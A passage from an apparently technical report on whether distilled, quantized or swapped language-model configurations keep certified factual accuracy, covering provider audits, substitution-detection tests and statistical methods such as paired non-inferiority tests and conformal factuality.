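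The 2025 paper proposes another remedy: adding, towards the end of training, a small number of facts the model has already learned. It reports that this reduces the tendency to hallucinate. Developers can use either remedy and still distill, so "distilled" in a model's name reveals little about how often it guesses instead of abstaining. A small model can also be more cautious than a larger one in the same family. For example, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains far more often than the full model on SimpleQA.

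### Small models with a large model's name

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has described the origin of its distilled models in unusual detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company used its large reasoning model R1 to generate 800,000 samples and fine-tuned existing open models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the one with 8 billion is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

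DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is therefore a Qwen model trained to write like R1. It acquired most of its facts when Alibaba trained it, and distillation copies R1's facts only where they appear in the samples. A customer who knows only that a service runs "DeepSeek-R1" could be using another company's model with different knowledge.

DeepSeek compared these students on competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The 7B student solved 92.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics questions. None of the tests was a closed-book factual benchmark such as SimpleQA, so the published scores that make the students look close to much larger models do not measure factual recall, which is likely to be a small model's weakest ability.

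Even a perfect copy of R1 might not be very truthful, so an assessor who knows how well a student imitates its teacher also needs to know how truthful the teacher is. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tested long factual answers on six benchmarks and found that R1 made more false claims than DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's model without the extra reasoning training, while giving less detail. Similarly, 38.3% of the claims made by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, were correct, compared with 51.4% for its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen-2.5-32B.

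Customers know less about how most commercial model families were trained. The names of GPT-5's mini and nano versions don't indicate whether OpenAI distilled them from the large model, trained them separately or did some of each. Names such as "flash" describe only speed and price. He et al. cite technical reports from Google's Gemma team and from Meta as examples of the growing use of distillation, so the practice is common among large developers even where a product page doesn't mention it.

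Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, point out that developers often withhold the training text and recipe as well, so outsiders can't repeat a distillation to see what it changed. They also warn that a student can match its teacher's perplexity and still differ in truthfulness. In their experiments, they adjusted the weights of finished GPT-2 students to favour true answers over false ones on TruthfulQA. This preference improved by 1.6% to 4.8%, while perplexity worsened by 1.56% at most and in one case improved. A developer could make a similar adjustment, in either direction, without it showing in perplexity, the usual quality check.

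### Size or distillation?

A student usually differs from its teacher in size as well as training, so comparing them mixes two effects. On SimpleQA, the mini and nano versions of GPT-5 get far fewer questions right than the full thinking model. Even if OpenAI distilled both small models, those gaps wouldn't isolate the effect of distillation, because any model with far fewer parameters would probably know many fewer facts.

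Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how strongly size affects recall. They asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad to very obscure, and had software check every title, author, year and journal. They then fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(a \log_{10} P + b \log_{10} S + c)$$

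where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The letters *a*, *b* and *c* stand for fitted constants. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality across all 16 models and 74% to 94% within single families.

In the middle of the curve, a model with a tenth of the parameters scored about 22 to 24 points lower out of 100 in the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Scores were about 8 points lower on a topic with a tenth as many published works. A tenfold reduction in parameters therefore lowered the score about as much as moving to a topic with several hundred times fewer works. On Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a tenfold difference in size corresponded to a difference of about 16 points.

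These figures are much larger than the 1.3 points that He's student models lost to plain distillation in mid-training, and post-training largely erased that loss. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that when a provider replaces a large model with a distilled small one, most of the factual loss comes from having fewer parameters. The fits by Smith and colleagues can't isolate the effect of distillation because they don't compare distilled and undistilled models of the same size. About 40% of the variation across families also remains unexplained, and differences in training data and method may account for some of it.

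Anyone could run a cleaner test on the DeepSeek family, because the distilled models and the models they were fine-tuned from are public. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has the same number of parameters as the Qwen model it started from. If the two gave different numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the same closed-book questions, the fine-tuning on R1's text would be the cause. The test couldn't show whether the difference came from the facts in that text or from its long reasoning. Only the developer could run this test on a hosted model such as GPT-5 mini, because it requires a model of the same size trained without the teacher.

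## Can a user tell which configuration is answering?

A customer of a hosted model sees its name and its answers, and has to trust the provider about the rest of the configuration. Someone with a trusted copy of the model can now detect most model swaps with a few hundred requests, often for less than a dollar. Quantization is harder to detect, and a test that finds a difference usually can't show whether the answers have become less accurate.

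### Who chooses each setting

The developer trains the weights, but whoever runs the servers chooses the number format, the chips and the serving software. For an open-weight model, a separate hosting company often runs the servers. Customers who use the model through an API write their own system prompt and choose among the decoding settings the API offers. In an app, the app's operator does both.

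*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven providers as of March 2025. Seven gave customers full control of decoding settings such as temperature and top-p, while Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI gave partial control. The comparison doesn't cover number formats or the temperature used when a customer sets none.

Companies that host language models have disclosed little about number formats. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Only two disclosed any optimisation that changes a model's outputs. Together AI mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a new question has a similar meaning.

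A provider can also route requests to different models or servers. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model, and mini versions that take over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts, lets customers choose a specific host and turn off automatic fallback.

A version number in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the same model will keep answering. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. The company listed the change in its public changelog, but customers who didn't read it could easily have missed the switch.

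### Serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 while the model names stayed the same. The company says bugs alone caused the problems and that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users whose requests reached a wrong server were likely to be sent back to it, so an average across all users would understate the harm to them. If the wrong servers doubled the share of false answers from 10% to 20%, the overall share in that worst hour would rise only to 11.6%, but a user stuck on a wrong server would get 20%.

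The second fault gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English reply. The third, in the software that finds the most probable tokens, sometimes dropped the top one. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, greedy decoding would then answer Sydney instead of Canberra.

Anthropic had already found a similar problem at temperature zero in December 2024. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. This mismatch changed the decoding rule, and a customer who had set the temperature to zero would have had no way of knowing.

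Users began to report worse answers in early August, but the company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 9 September, more than a month after the first fault began, Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted dates for the faults from the company's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025). The post-mortem gives the share of requests affected but no figure for factual accuracy.

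### Comparing two sets of answers

A single answer reveals little about a configuration, because random sampling produces different answers from the same model. Gao and colleagues instead compare many answers from a service with many from a reference copy of the weights. In their main experiments, each model continued 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages about ten times each, generating up to 50 tokens at temperature 1.

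For each pair of continuations of the same passage, the test counts the positions where both have the same token. Averaging these counts gives a measure of distance:

$$D = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{SS} - 2\bar{k}_{RS}$$

The first average is over pairs of continuations from the reference, the second over pairs from the service, and the third over pairs with one from each. If two continuations from the same source agree at 20 positions on average, but continuations from different sources agree at only 17, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, the distance should be close to zero.

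To check whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the tester can pool the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of these splits give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

In trials with known changes, including watermarks and several number formats, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with 250 answers from each source. It did much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could always detect swaps between model families, but detected swaps between two Llama models about three times in four.

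Gao and colleagues then tested 31 Llama services from the nine hosts, for less than $1 per audit. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. They flagged eleven: all four from Perplexity, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

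All four of Together AI's services passed, although the company had disclosed using quantization. Either these services ran unrounded weights or the test was too weak to detect the rounding. The paper declares a conflict of interest, because Liang co-founded Together AI, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

### What these tests miss

Cai and colleagues tested whether a dishonest provider could escape detection, and found that rounding the weights was often enough. They trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training examples for each version. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same approach had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

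They also got weaker results from the two-sample test. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit rounding less than 20% of the time, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that it detected 8-bit versions well. It is unclear why the results differ. The test worked better on larger models, but if the provider sent only 20% of requests to the rounded version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

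Standard benchmarks were also poor at detecting a changed configuration. Rounding to FP8 changed the MMLU scores of five models by less than half a point. Llama-3-8B lost 5 points on a set of mathematics problems, but scores on that test also varied between runs. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can blame a low score on that setting, and one that recognises benchmark questions can send them to the original model.

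Requiring greedy answers to match exactly is too strict a test. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same models, and the outputs never matched exactly. Differences in hardware and software can change a token even when the weights and settings are the same, so an auditor who required identical text would accuse honest providers.

Log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, are more sensitive and can reveal even quantization. But the auditor needs a reference copy of the model, and four of the eleven providers returned no log probabilities. Secure hardware offers stronger evidence because the chip can confirm which software and weights it is running. In one test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output speed by less than 3%. However, the provider has to adopt the system, and customers have to trust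 the chip's manufacturer.

### Cheaper tests from 2025 and 2026

Later tests need far fewer tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use the log probabilities of a single output token (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). They report that this test can detect one step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model from its output text alone. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost tied for first place, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie. If two tokens have equal scores and one score rises by 0.01, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25% at temperature 1, but to more than 99.99% at temperature 0.001.

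One study monitored 53 services daily for 23 days, using up to five prompts and three answers to each, and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched Together AI's redirection of a Mistral model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per service per year. The method compares a service with its own past, so it can't reveal that the provider was already serving the wrong model when monitoring began. The controlled experiments covered fine-tuning, removed weights and random noise, but not quantization.

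Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audit relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. Their method asks a model to choose repeatedly from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they choose most often. Each audit sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares the choices with 1,000 stored reference answers per prompt. Across 240 pairings of 16 current models, the method detected most complete substitutions of one model for another. For the four models in the cost analysis, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit.

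The same test can reject a service that is running the right model. When Miao and colleagues kept DeepSeek's model but added an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, the test rejected it at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. An assessor therefore can't tell from a failed audit whether the model or its settings changed. The pairings also included no quantized versions.

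In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to detect a substituted model while ignoring changes in settings. Their test uses obscure numerical questions to which the reference model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong. Other models often answer differently. The test flagged all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 checks of the correct model. It also accepted the correct model in all 30 checks with varied system prompts, temperatures and supplied documents.

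That tolerance protects honest resellers from false accusations, but it makes the test unsuitable for verifying a certified temperature or system prompt. Fang and colleagues also audited 28 services on six real relay platforms and flagged seven of the services. On one platform, answers from the service sold as Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the reference answers on 47.9% of the questions, while the reference's own answers differed from its earlier ones on 4.3%.

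### Different answers and less accurate answers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy as part of an audit of unofficial resellers whose services academic researchers had used in 187 papers. Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a medical test, through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of three unofficial services. A customer relying on the official score would have greatly overestimated the accuracy of these services, whatever the cause of the gap.

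Zhang and colleagues tested for substitution separately from accuracy, because an unstable service could also lower accuracy. They checked whether the style of each service's answers matched that of another model. Of 24 services, 11 failed this check and three more differed substantially from the official model.

A large difference in outputs also does not necessarily mean lower accuracy. In Gao and colleagues' data, the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a programming test. Two services can get the same questions wrong in different ways, and a change can correct mistakes. Suppose a reference model gives stable but false answers to 100 of 300 questions, and a new version corrects 30 of them and changes no other answers. The new version would disagree with the reference on 10% of the questions, and a test of agreement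 could flag it because of those corrections.

A service can pass the test and still have lost accuracy. Fang and colleagues used 317 questions for GPT-5.4, and the reference's own answers varied between runs on 1.6% of them. By their formula, a service's answers have to differ from the reference's on about 20 questions, or 6.3%, before the test flags it. A version that lost the correct answer on 4% of the questions would pass, even though that loss could determine whether a system meets its certified threshold.

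A small set of general prompts will probably miss a small loss of rare facts. If a change affects the answers to 1% of questions, a random set of 25 questions will include none of them 78% of the time. Quantization also slightly shifts the probabilities of ordinary words, so a test using general prompts may still detect the change, but it wouldn't show that any facts had been lost.

Most of these methods also assume that the provider has swapped the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes cases where behaviour changes although the provider considers the model to be the same. Anthropic's faults fit that description, and so may the difference Roig found in DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate between servers. A provider can therefore truthfully say that it hasn't changed the model, even though the model's answers no longer meet the certified accuracy.

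## How can a changed configuration be shown to keep its certified accuracy?

An assessor who can run both the certified and changed configurations can ask each the same questions and compare the answers one by one. The assessor has to decide beforehand how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable, then collect enough answers to rule out a larger one. Ruling out a loss of more than 1 percentage point often takes more than 6,000 questions. Other methods limit how often a quantized model departs from the original, or how often an answer contains a false claim, but their guarantees hold only for the configuration and kind of question used to calibrate them.

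### Equal scores, different answers

Two configurations can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) use "flip" to mean an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They compared six quantized versions of a model with the 16-bit original on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original's, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights caused almost no flips.

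The flip rate depends on the task and the quantization method. A 4-bit format from bitsandbytes flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU and 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. On TriviaQA, where the large models in the study got about 80% right, the rate was 2% to 4%. On MMLU, one 8-bit method changed 1.6% of Yi-34b's right answers, while another changed 36.4%.

Gains nearly cancel losses, even though a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model's confidence. When a model is wrong, its first and second choices are usually closer together, so a small rounding error swaps them more easily. With the 4-bit format, Llama-2-70B changed 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model that got 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right would lose 30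 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. A third of those 53 would land on the right option by chance, adding 18 right answers. Accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

This cancellation depends partly on the multiple-choice format. An open question about a founding year has hundreds of possible wrong answers, so a wrong answer that changes will rarely become right. That may be one reason the models in Sathyanarayanan and Xu's closed-book tests lost about three right answers for every one they gained. A stable multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that closed-book accuracy is stable.

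In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) calculate limits on how much two equally accurate versions of a model can differ in *correctness agreement*, the share of questions that both get right. If both versions are 60% accurate, that share can be anything from 20% to 60%. At 20%, four in five answers have changed from right to wrong or the reverse, while at 60% none have.

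Their measurements are harder to interpret than their proof. They report a flip rate of 31.8% for a 6-bit version of Mistral-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions, but that figure includes questions that both versions got wrong. Their accuracy table implies a rate of about 15%, and even that may not be due to rounding. Mistral-7B's accuracy drops from 80.8% to 71.0% between the original and the 8-bit version, then hardly changes down to 4 bits, while Vicuna-7B's rises by 10 points between the original and the 8-bit version. This pattern suggests that the original and quantized models were tested under different conditions.

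A person with access to both models' probabilities can estimate flips without knowing the right answers. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study of 802 altered copies of 19 models that relates changes in the top answer to the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. When rounding changed the probabilities of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne from 67%, 24% and 9% to 50%, 30% and 20% in the earlier example, the distance was 17%. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), the average distance was close to the share of top answers that changed. The distance doesn't show whether the new answers are better or worse.

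Dutta and colleagues also found that models with many flips wrote worse replies on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scored. But a truthfulness certificate states an average, so flips alone don't violate it. Flips matter to an assessor mainly because their rate determines how many questions a comparison needs.

### Flips without a change of settings

Some answers flip even when nobody has changed the model. Computers round after every addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and which other requests are running at the same time. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out that this can change answers even at temperature zero. They cite work in which the accuracy of reasoning models varied by up to 9% for this reason alone.

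An assessor should run the certified configuration twice and count the flips between the two runs. *Sirius-Tiamat* cites a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that does something similar, counting only the flips beyond those caused by restarts and by changes of software or batch.

Numerical noise of this kind makes a comparison less precise, but it shouldn't systematically favour either version. Two runs of the same configuration are equally likely to answer any given question correctly, so losses and gains balance on average. If quantization removes more right answers than it adds, a test with enough questions will still show the difference.

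### A paired comparison

For example, configuration A from the first section answered 600 of 1,000 closed-book questions correctly. On the same questions, a quantized variant gets 60 of those 600 wrong but correctly answers 40 that A missed.

| | Variant right | Variant not right |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 540 | 60 |
| Original not right | 40 | 360 |

Accuracy falls from 60% to 58%. With *b* losses, *c* gains and *N* questions, the fall and its standard error are

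$$d = \frac{b-c}{N} \qquad\qquad SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

The fall here is 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.0 point. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 0.0 to 4.0 points.

Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the 100 flips. If the variant were exactly as accurate as the original, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and there would be 60 or more losses 2.8% of the time. The fall is therefore just significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. In a two-sided test, which also allows for an improvement, the figure is 5.7% and the fall is not significant.

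Comparing only the two totals would discard most of this information. If the assessor treated 600 and 580 as results from two separate sets of questions, the 95% interval would run from −2.3 to 6.3 points. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for a typical quantized model this mistake makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. They used the paired test on several sets of questions to show that a fall of 0.79 points in Llama-3.1 8B, after its cache and attention calculations were rounded, was very unlikely to be chance. They criticise Dutta and colleagues for treating all differences below 2 points as negligible, since many of them are real losses.

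They also suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, and report that this can shorten MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by almost half, so detecting damage takes less computation. But a loss of 1 point on the full set becomes a loss of about 2 points on the shortened one, so an assessor has to convert the result before comparing it with a certified accuracy.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

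A significance test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, so a test with few questions can miss a real loss. If the assessor had asked only 100 questions, and the variant had lost 6 right answers and gained 4, the fall would again be 2 points. It would be far from significant, because a fair coin gives 6 or more heads in 10 tosses 38% of the time. The 95% interval for the fall would run from −4 to 8 points, so a provider could truthfully report "no significant difference" for a variant that had lost 8 points of accuracy.

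A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The assessor first fixes a margin, the largest loss that still counts as no worse, and then assumes that the variant's loss is at least that large. The variant passes only if the data rule this out, so the whole interval has to lie below the margin. With a margin of 3 points, the variant in the 1,000-question example fails because its interval reaches 4.0. The fall in accuracy is barely detectable, but the data don't rule out a loss of 3 points or more.

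The result also depends on whether the certificate measures accuracy or false answers. Suppose that 40 of the 60 lost answers became false and 20 became abstentions, that 30 of the 40 gained answers had been false and 10 had been abstentions, and that no other question changed category. False answers then rise by 40 − 30 = 10, or 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 2.6. The variant passes a 3-point margin for false answers but fails it for accuracy, so an assessor who picks the measure after seeing the data could either certify or reject it.

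### How many questions a margin needs

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning such a test. If a share *f* of the answers flips and the margin is *m*, the number of questions is

$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2 \, f}{m^2}$$

where *z*₁ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of passing a variant that loses as much as the margin, and *z*₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of passing one that loses nothing. The table gives rounded results.

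| Flip rate | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 800 | 340 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 1,500 | 690 |
| 20% | 12,400 | 3,100 | 1,400 |

At the flip rate in the worked example, testing against a 1-point margin requires about 6,200 questions, slightly more than AA-Omniscience contains. Using the stricter two-sided 95% interval raises this to about 7,850. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions required.

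These counts apply when the variant is exactly as accurate as the original. If its true accuracy is half a point lower, a 1-point margin leaves only half a point to spare, and the number of questions needed rises from 6,200 to almost 25,000. A variant whose true loss exceeds the margin will not reliably pass, however many questions are used.

Singh presents the formula for an *equivalence* test, which must rule out both gains and losses larger than the margin. The stated 80% chance of passing is correct for the one-sided test described above, but the chance of passing both halves of an equivalence test is only about 60%. Raising that to 80% would take about 8,600 questions in the 10% case. A truthfulness certificate needs only the one-sided test, because nobody is harmed if the variant is more accurate.

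The number of questions needed depends more on the flip rate than on how difficult the questions are. For a 2-point margin, Singh's tables list 2,164 questions for MMLU, where 14% of answers typically flip, and 749 for GPQA, a much harder science test where fewer than 5% do. The tables don't cover closed-book factual tests such as SimpleQA, so an assessor would first have to measure the flip rate in a pilot.

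An assessor can get thousands of fresh questions by generating them. *Lumos* (2025), a system for specifying certificates, includes an example built on PrimeKG, a database of drugs and diseases. A program picks a drug at random, picks one disease that it treats and another for which doctors should avoid it, and asks which drug fits both. It adds three wrong options in random order. Because the program defines the population of questions exactly, an assessor can draw as many as the margin requires and put the same ones to both configurations. This example also supplies text about the drug and the diseases, so it measures reading comprehension more than closed-book accuracy.

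### What published claims of equivalence report

Singh also audited existing claims against this standard, covering 17 statements from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation that a compressed model is about as good as its original. Of these, 16 met the audit's rules. None fixed a numerical margin in advance, and none released the question-by-question results for the tasks in its claim, so outsiders cannot rerun the comparison. Five gave too little information to judge the size of the test.

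Ten of the 11 claims that Singh could assess rested on enough test questions for a 2-point margin. The eleventh, from the original GPTQ paper, used 1,838 questions but needed an estimated 2,010. Whether it falls short depends on a flip rate that Singh had to estimate from other models. These question counts are totals across each claim's benchmarks, so they reveal little about any one ability, such as recalling facts. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false.

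A larger collection of public results includes 1,707 comparisons, each comparing a compressed model with its original on one task. The median flip rate was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two models had the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but some answers had flipped in 128 of those.

| | Community versions of 2023-era models | Red Hat's Llama 3.1 versions |
|---|---|---|
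| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median change in accuracy | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Shown equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significant difference | 26.5% | 6.1% |

Newer methods change the answers much less. But more than two-thirds of the comparisons in each group show neither a significant difference nor equivalence. Many of them have too few questions to establish either.

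Singh's own experiment suggests that naming the quantization method isn't enough to identify a variant. Singh applied GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits to four models, repeating each combination with five random samples of calibration text from the same source. Each model took two tests, and in five of the eight model-test pairs, the better method changed with the sample. An assessor who has tested one GPTQ file therefore can't assume that another made with the same settings will do equally well.

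Both configurations also need the same scorer. In one of Singh's tests, changing the rule for extracting the final answer raised a model's score on school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the model's output was the same.

### From the margin back to the certificate

A variant that passes a non-inferiority test earns a weaker certificate than the original configuration's. Configuration A's 600 right answers supported the claim "at least 57% right". If a variant passes with a 3-point margin, the two results together support only "at least 54% right" for the variant. The risks of error also add up, so if each result has 95% confidence, the conclusion has at least 90%.

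The assessor can instead test the variant directly against the certified threshold. With 580 right answers out of 1,000, the variant in the example does not support the 57% claim but does support "at least 55%" at 95% confidence, a stronger result than the indirect one. A direct test on fresh questions is usually simpler for an absolute claim, while the paired comparison is better for finding small losses because it isn't affected by how hard the questions happen to be.

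In either case, the guarantee applies to average accuracy over one population of questions and assumes that the test questions are a random sample from it. It does not protect a user whose question is among the 60 that the variant no longer answers correctly.

### Certifying one decision at a time

*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) presents CERTA, a method for deciding case by case whether a quantized model may replace the 16-bit original. They tested it on a narrow medical task in which one model extracts a disease name or an answer from a patient's notes and a second model accepts or rejects it.

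In CERTA, the quantized model gives one score to "accept" and another to "reject". If the gap between them is above a threshold, its decision stands. Otherwise, the software passes the case to the original model. To set the threshold, Lazem and Teahan ran both models on 1,250 calibration cases and tried 50 possible values. For each value, they counted how often the models disagreed among the cases with gaps above it and calculated an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate. CERTA uses the lowest threshold whose limit is at most the target. If the target is 5% and 1,000 cases lie above a threshold, the models can disagree on no more than about 30 of them, because the limit allows for chance and for the choice among 50 thresholds.

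The guarantee is that, with 90% confidence, the quantized model disagrees with the original on at most 5% of the decisions it is allowed to make. It assumes that future patients resemble the calibration patients. The strict form also requires choosing the candidate thresholds on one set of data and testing them on another. Lazem and Teahan provide that form, but the results below come from a less strict analysis that uses the same calibration data for both steps.

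They tested eleven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters at the 5% target.

| Format | Share of decisions the quantized model could make |
|---|---|
| 8-bit, plain rounding | 99.8% to 100% |
| 4-bit, plain rounding | 0% to 94% |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 82% to 100% |

Lazem and Teahan got their 8-bit result by rounding the numbers to 8 bits but storing them in 16, so it saved no memory. LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that does save memory, worked for most models but made two 70-billion-parameter models produce unusable output. NF4 did well on this task, even though it had the largest losses in Mekala and colleagues' tests on long documents. Choosing between "accept" and "reject" is much easier than finding a fact in 100,000 tokens, so a certificate for one task wouldn't carry over to the other.

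An average guarantee can also hide frequent disagreement on one type of decision. With NF4 and a single threshold, OpenBioLLM-70B met the 5% target overall, but 17.4% of its rejections disagreed with the original model. These disagreements were a small share of its decisions, so they barely affected the average. Setting separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections solved this but sent more cases to the original model.

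CERTA limits disagreement with the original model, so if the original wrongly accepts a diagnosis and the quantized model does the same, CERTA counts that as a success. If the original is wrong on 25% of a closed-book test, a 5% limit on disagreement would show only that the new system is wrong on at most 30%. Lazem and Teahan checked correctness separately against human labels for disease names and found only a weak link between agreement and accuracy. A service using CERTA must also keep the original model available for cases that fall below the threshold.

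### Behavioral Capacity Certificates

A provider may want to try many configurations, then use the same data to choose the best one and certify it. An ordinary test doesn't allow this, because the chosen configuration may have scored well by chance. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) derives a bound that holds for all configurations at once, so the provider can choose freely among them.

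The price is a penalty for complexity. Before seeing the data, the provider assigns a probability to every possible configuration. Configurations with identical losses on every permitted input count as one behaviour, and their probabilities add up to a total *M*. For a behaviour that makes no errors on *m* test inputs, the bound says that with confidence 1 − *δ* the true error rate is at most

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\ln(1/M) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

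Grouping configurations by behaviour lowers the penalty. If two of three equally probable configurations behave identically, their shared behaviour has *M* = 2/3 instead of 1/3, which reduces the penalty by exactly one bit. Rounding makes identical behaviour more common, because slightly different weights or activations can produce the same output.

The penalty is still very large for a real language model. Suppose a behaviour has the same total probability as a single 1,000-bit code. If it makes no errors on 10,000 test inputs, the upper bound on its error rate is 6.7% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.03% for an ordinary test of one configuration chosen in advance. A model with 7 billion 4-bit weights takes 28 billion bits to describe. Unless grouping saved most of those bits, a bound of 10% would require more than 180 billion test inputs.

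This is why the whole-model results come from tiny models. Eamaz and Soltanalian certified complete four-layer models with 9,472 parameters, whose task was to copy one of eight symbols from the input. They used 530,000 examples to bound the average loss at 0.60 to 0.66 bits per answer, compared with 4 bits for random guessing among the 16 symbols. Grouping equivalent configurations improved the bound by 2% to 5%.

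For larger models they certify much less. In OLMoE-1B-7B, they found 27,550 weights in the final layer that a provider may set to zero or reverse in sign, in any combination. Tests on 8,192 fresh pieces of text showed that the chance of any permitted change altering a required prediction is at most 0.26%. The result for SmolLM2-1.7B was similar. Both tests compare the edited model with the same quantized deployment before the edits, so they don't show that quantization itself was harmless. The required predictions are next tokens in ordinary text, and a model can keep making them while being factually wrong.

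### Calibrated limits on false claims

Conformal factuality aims to show that an answer contains no false claim, which is what a customer would care about most. Software splits each answer into individual claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those that score below a threshold. The threshold comes from calibration questions whose answers people have checked.

Take 99 such questions. For each one, the assessor finds the lowest threshold that would have deleted every false claim in the answer, then sorts the 99 values and uses the 90th. A new question also has such a value, though nobody knows it. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its value is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks. It is therefore at or below the chosen threshold at least 90% of the time, and in those cases every false claim disappears. In general, for *n* calibration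 questions and a permitted failure rate *α*, the assessor takes the value at rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The proof makes no assumption about how good the model or its confidence scores are. With poor scores, the software has to delete many true claims as well, and in the extreme it deletes everything. The 90% is also an average over questions, so the failure rate may be much higher on obscure topics.

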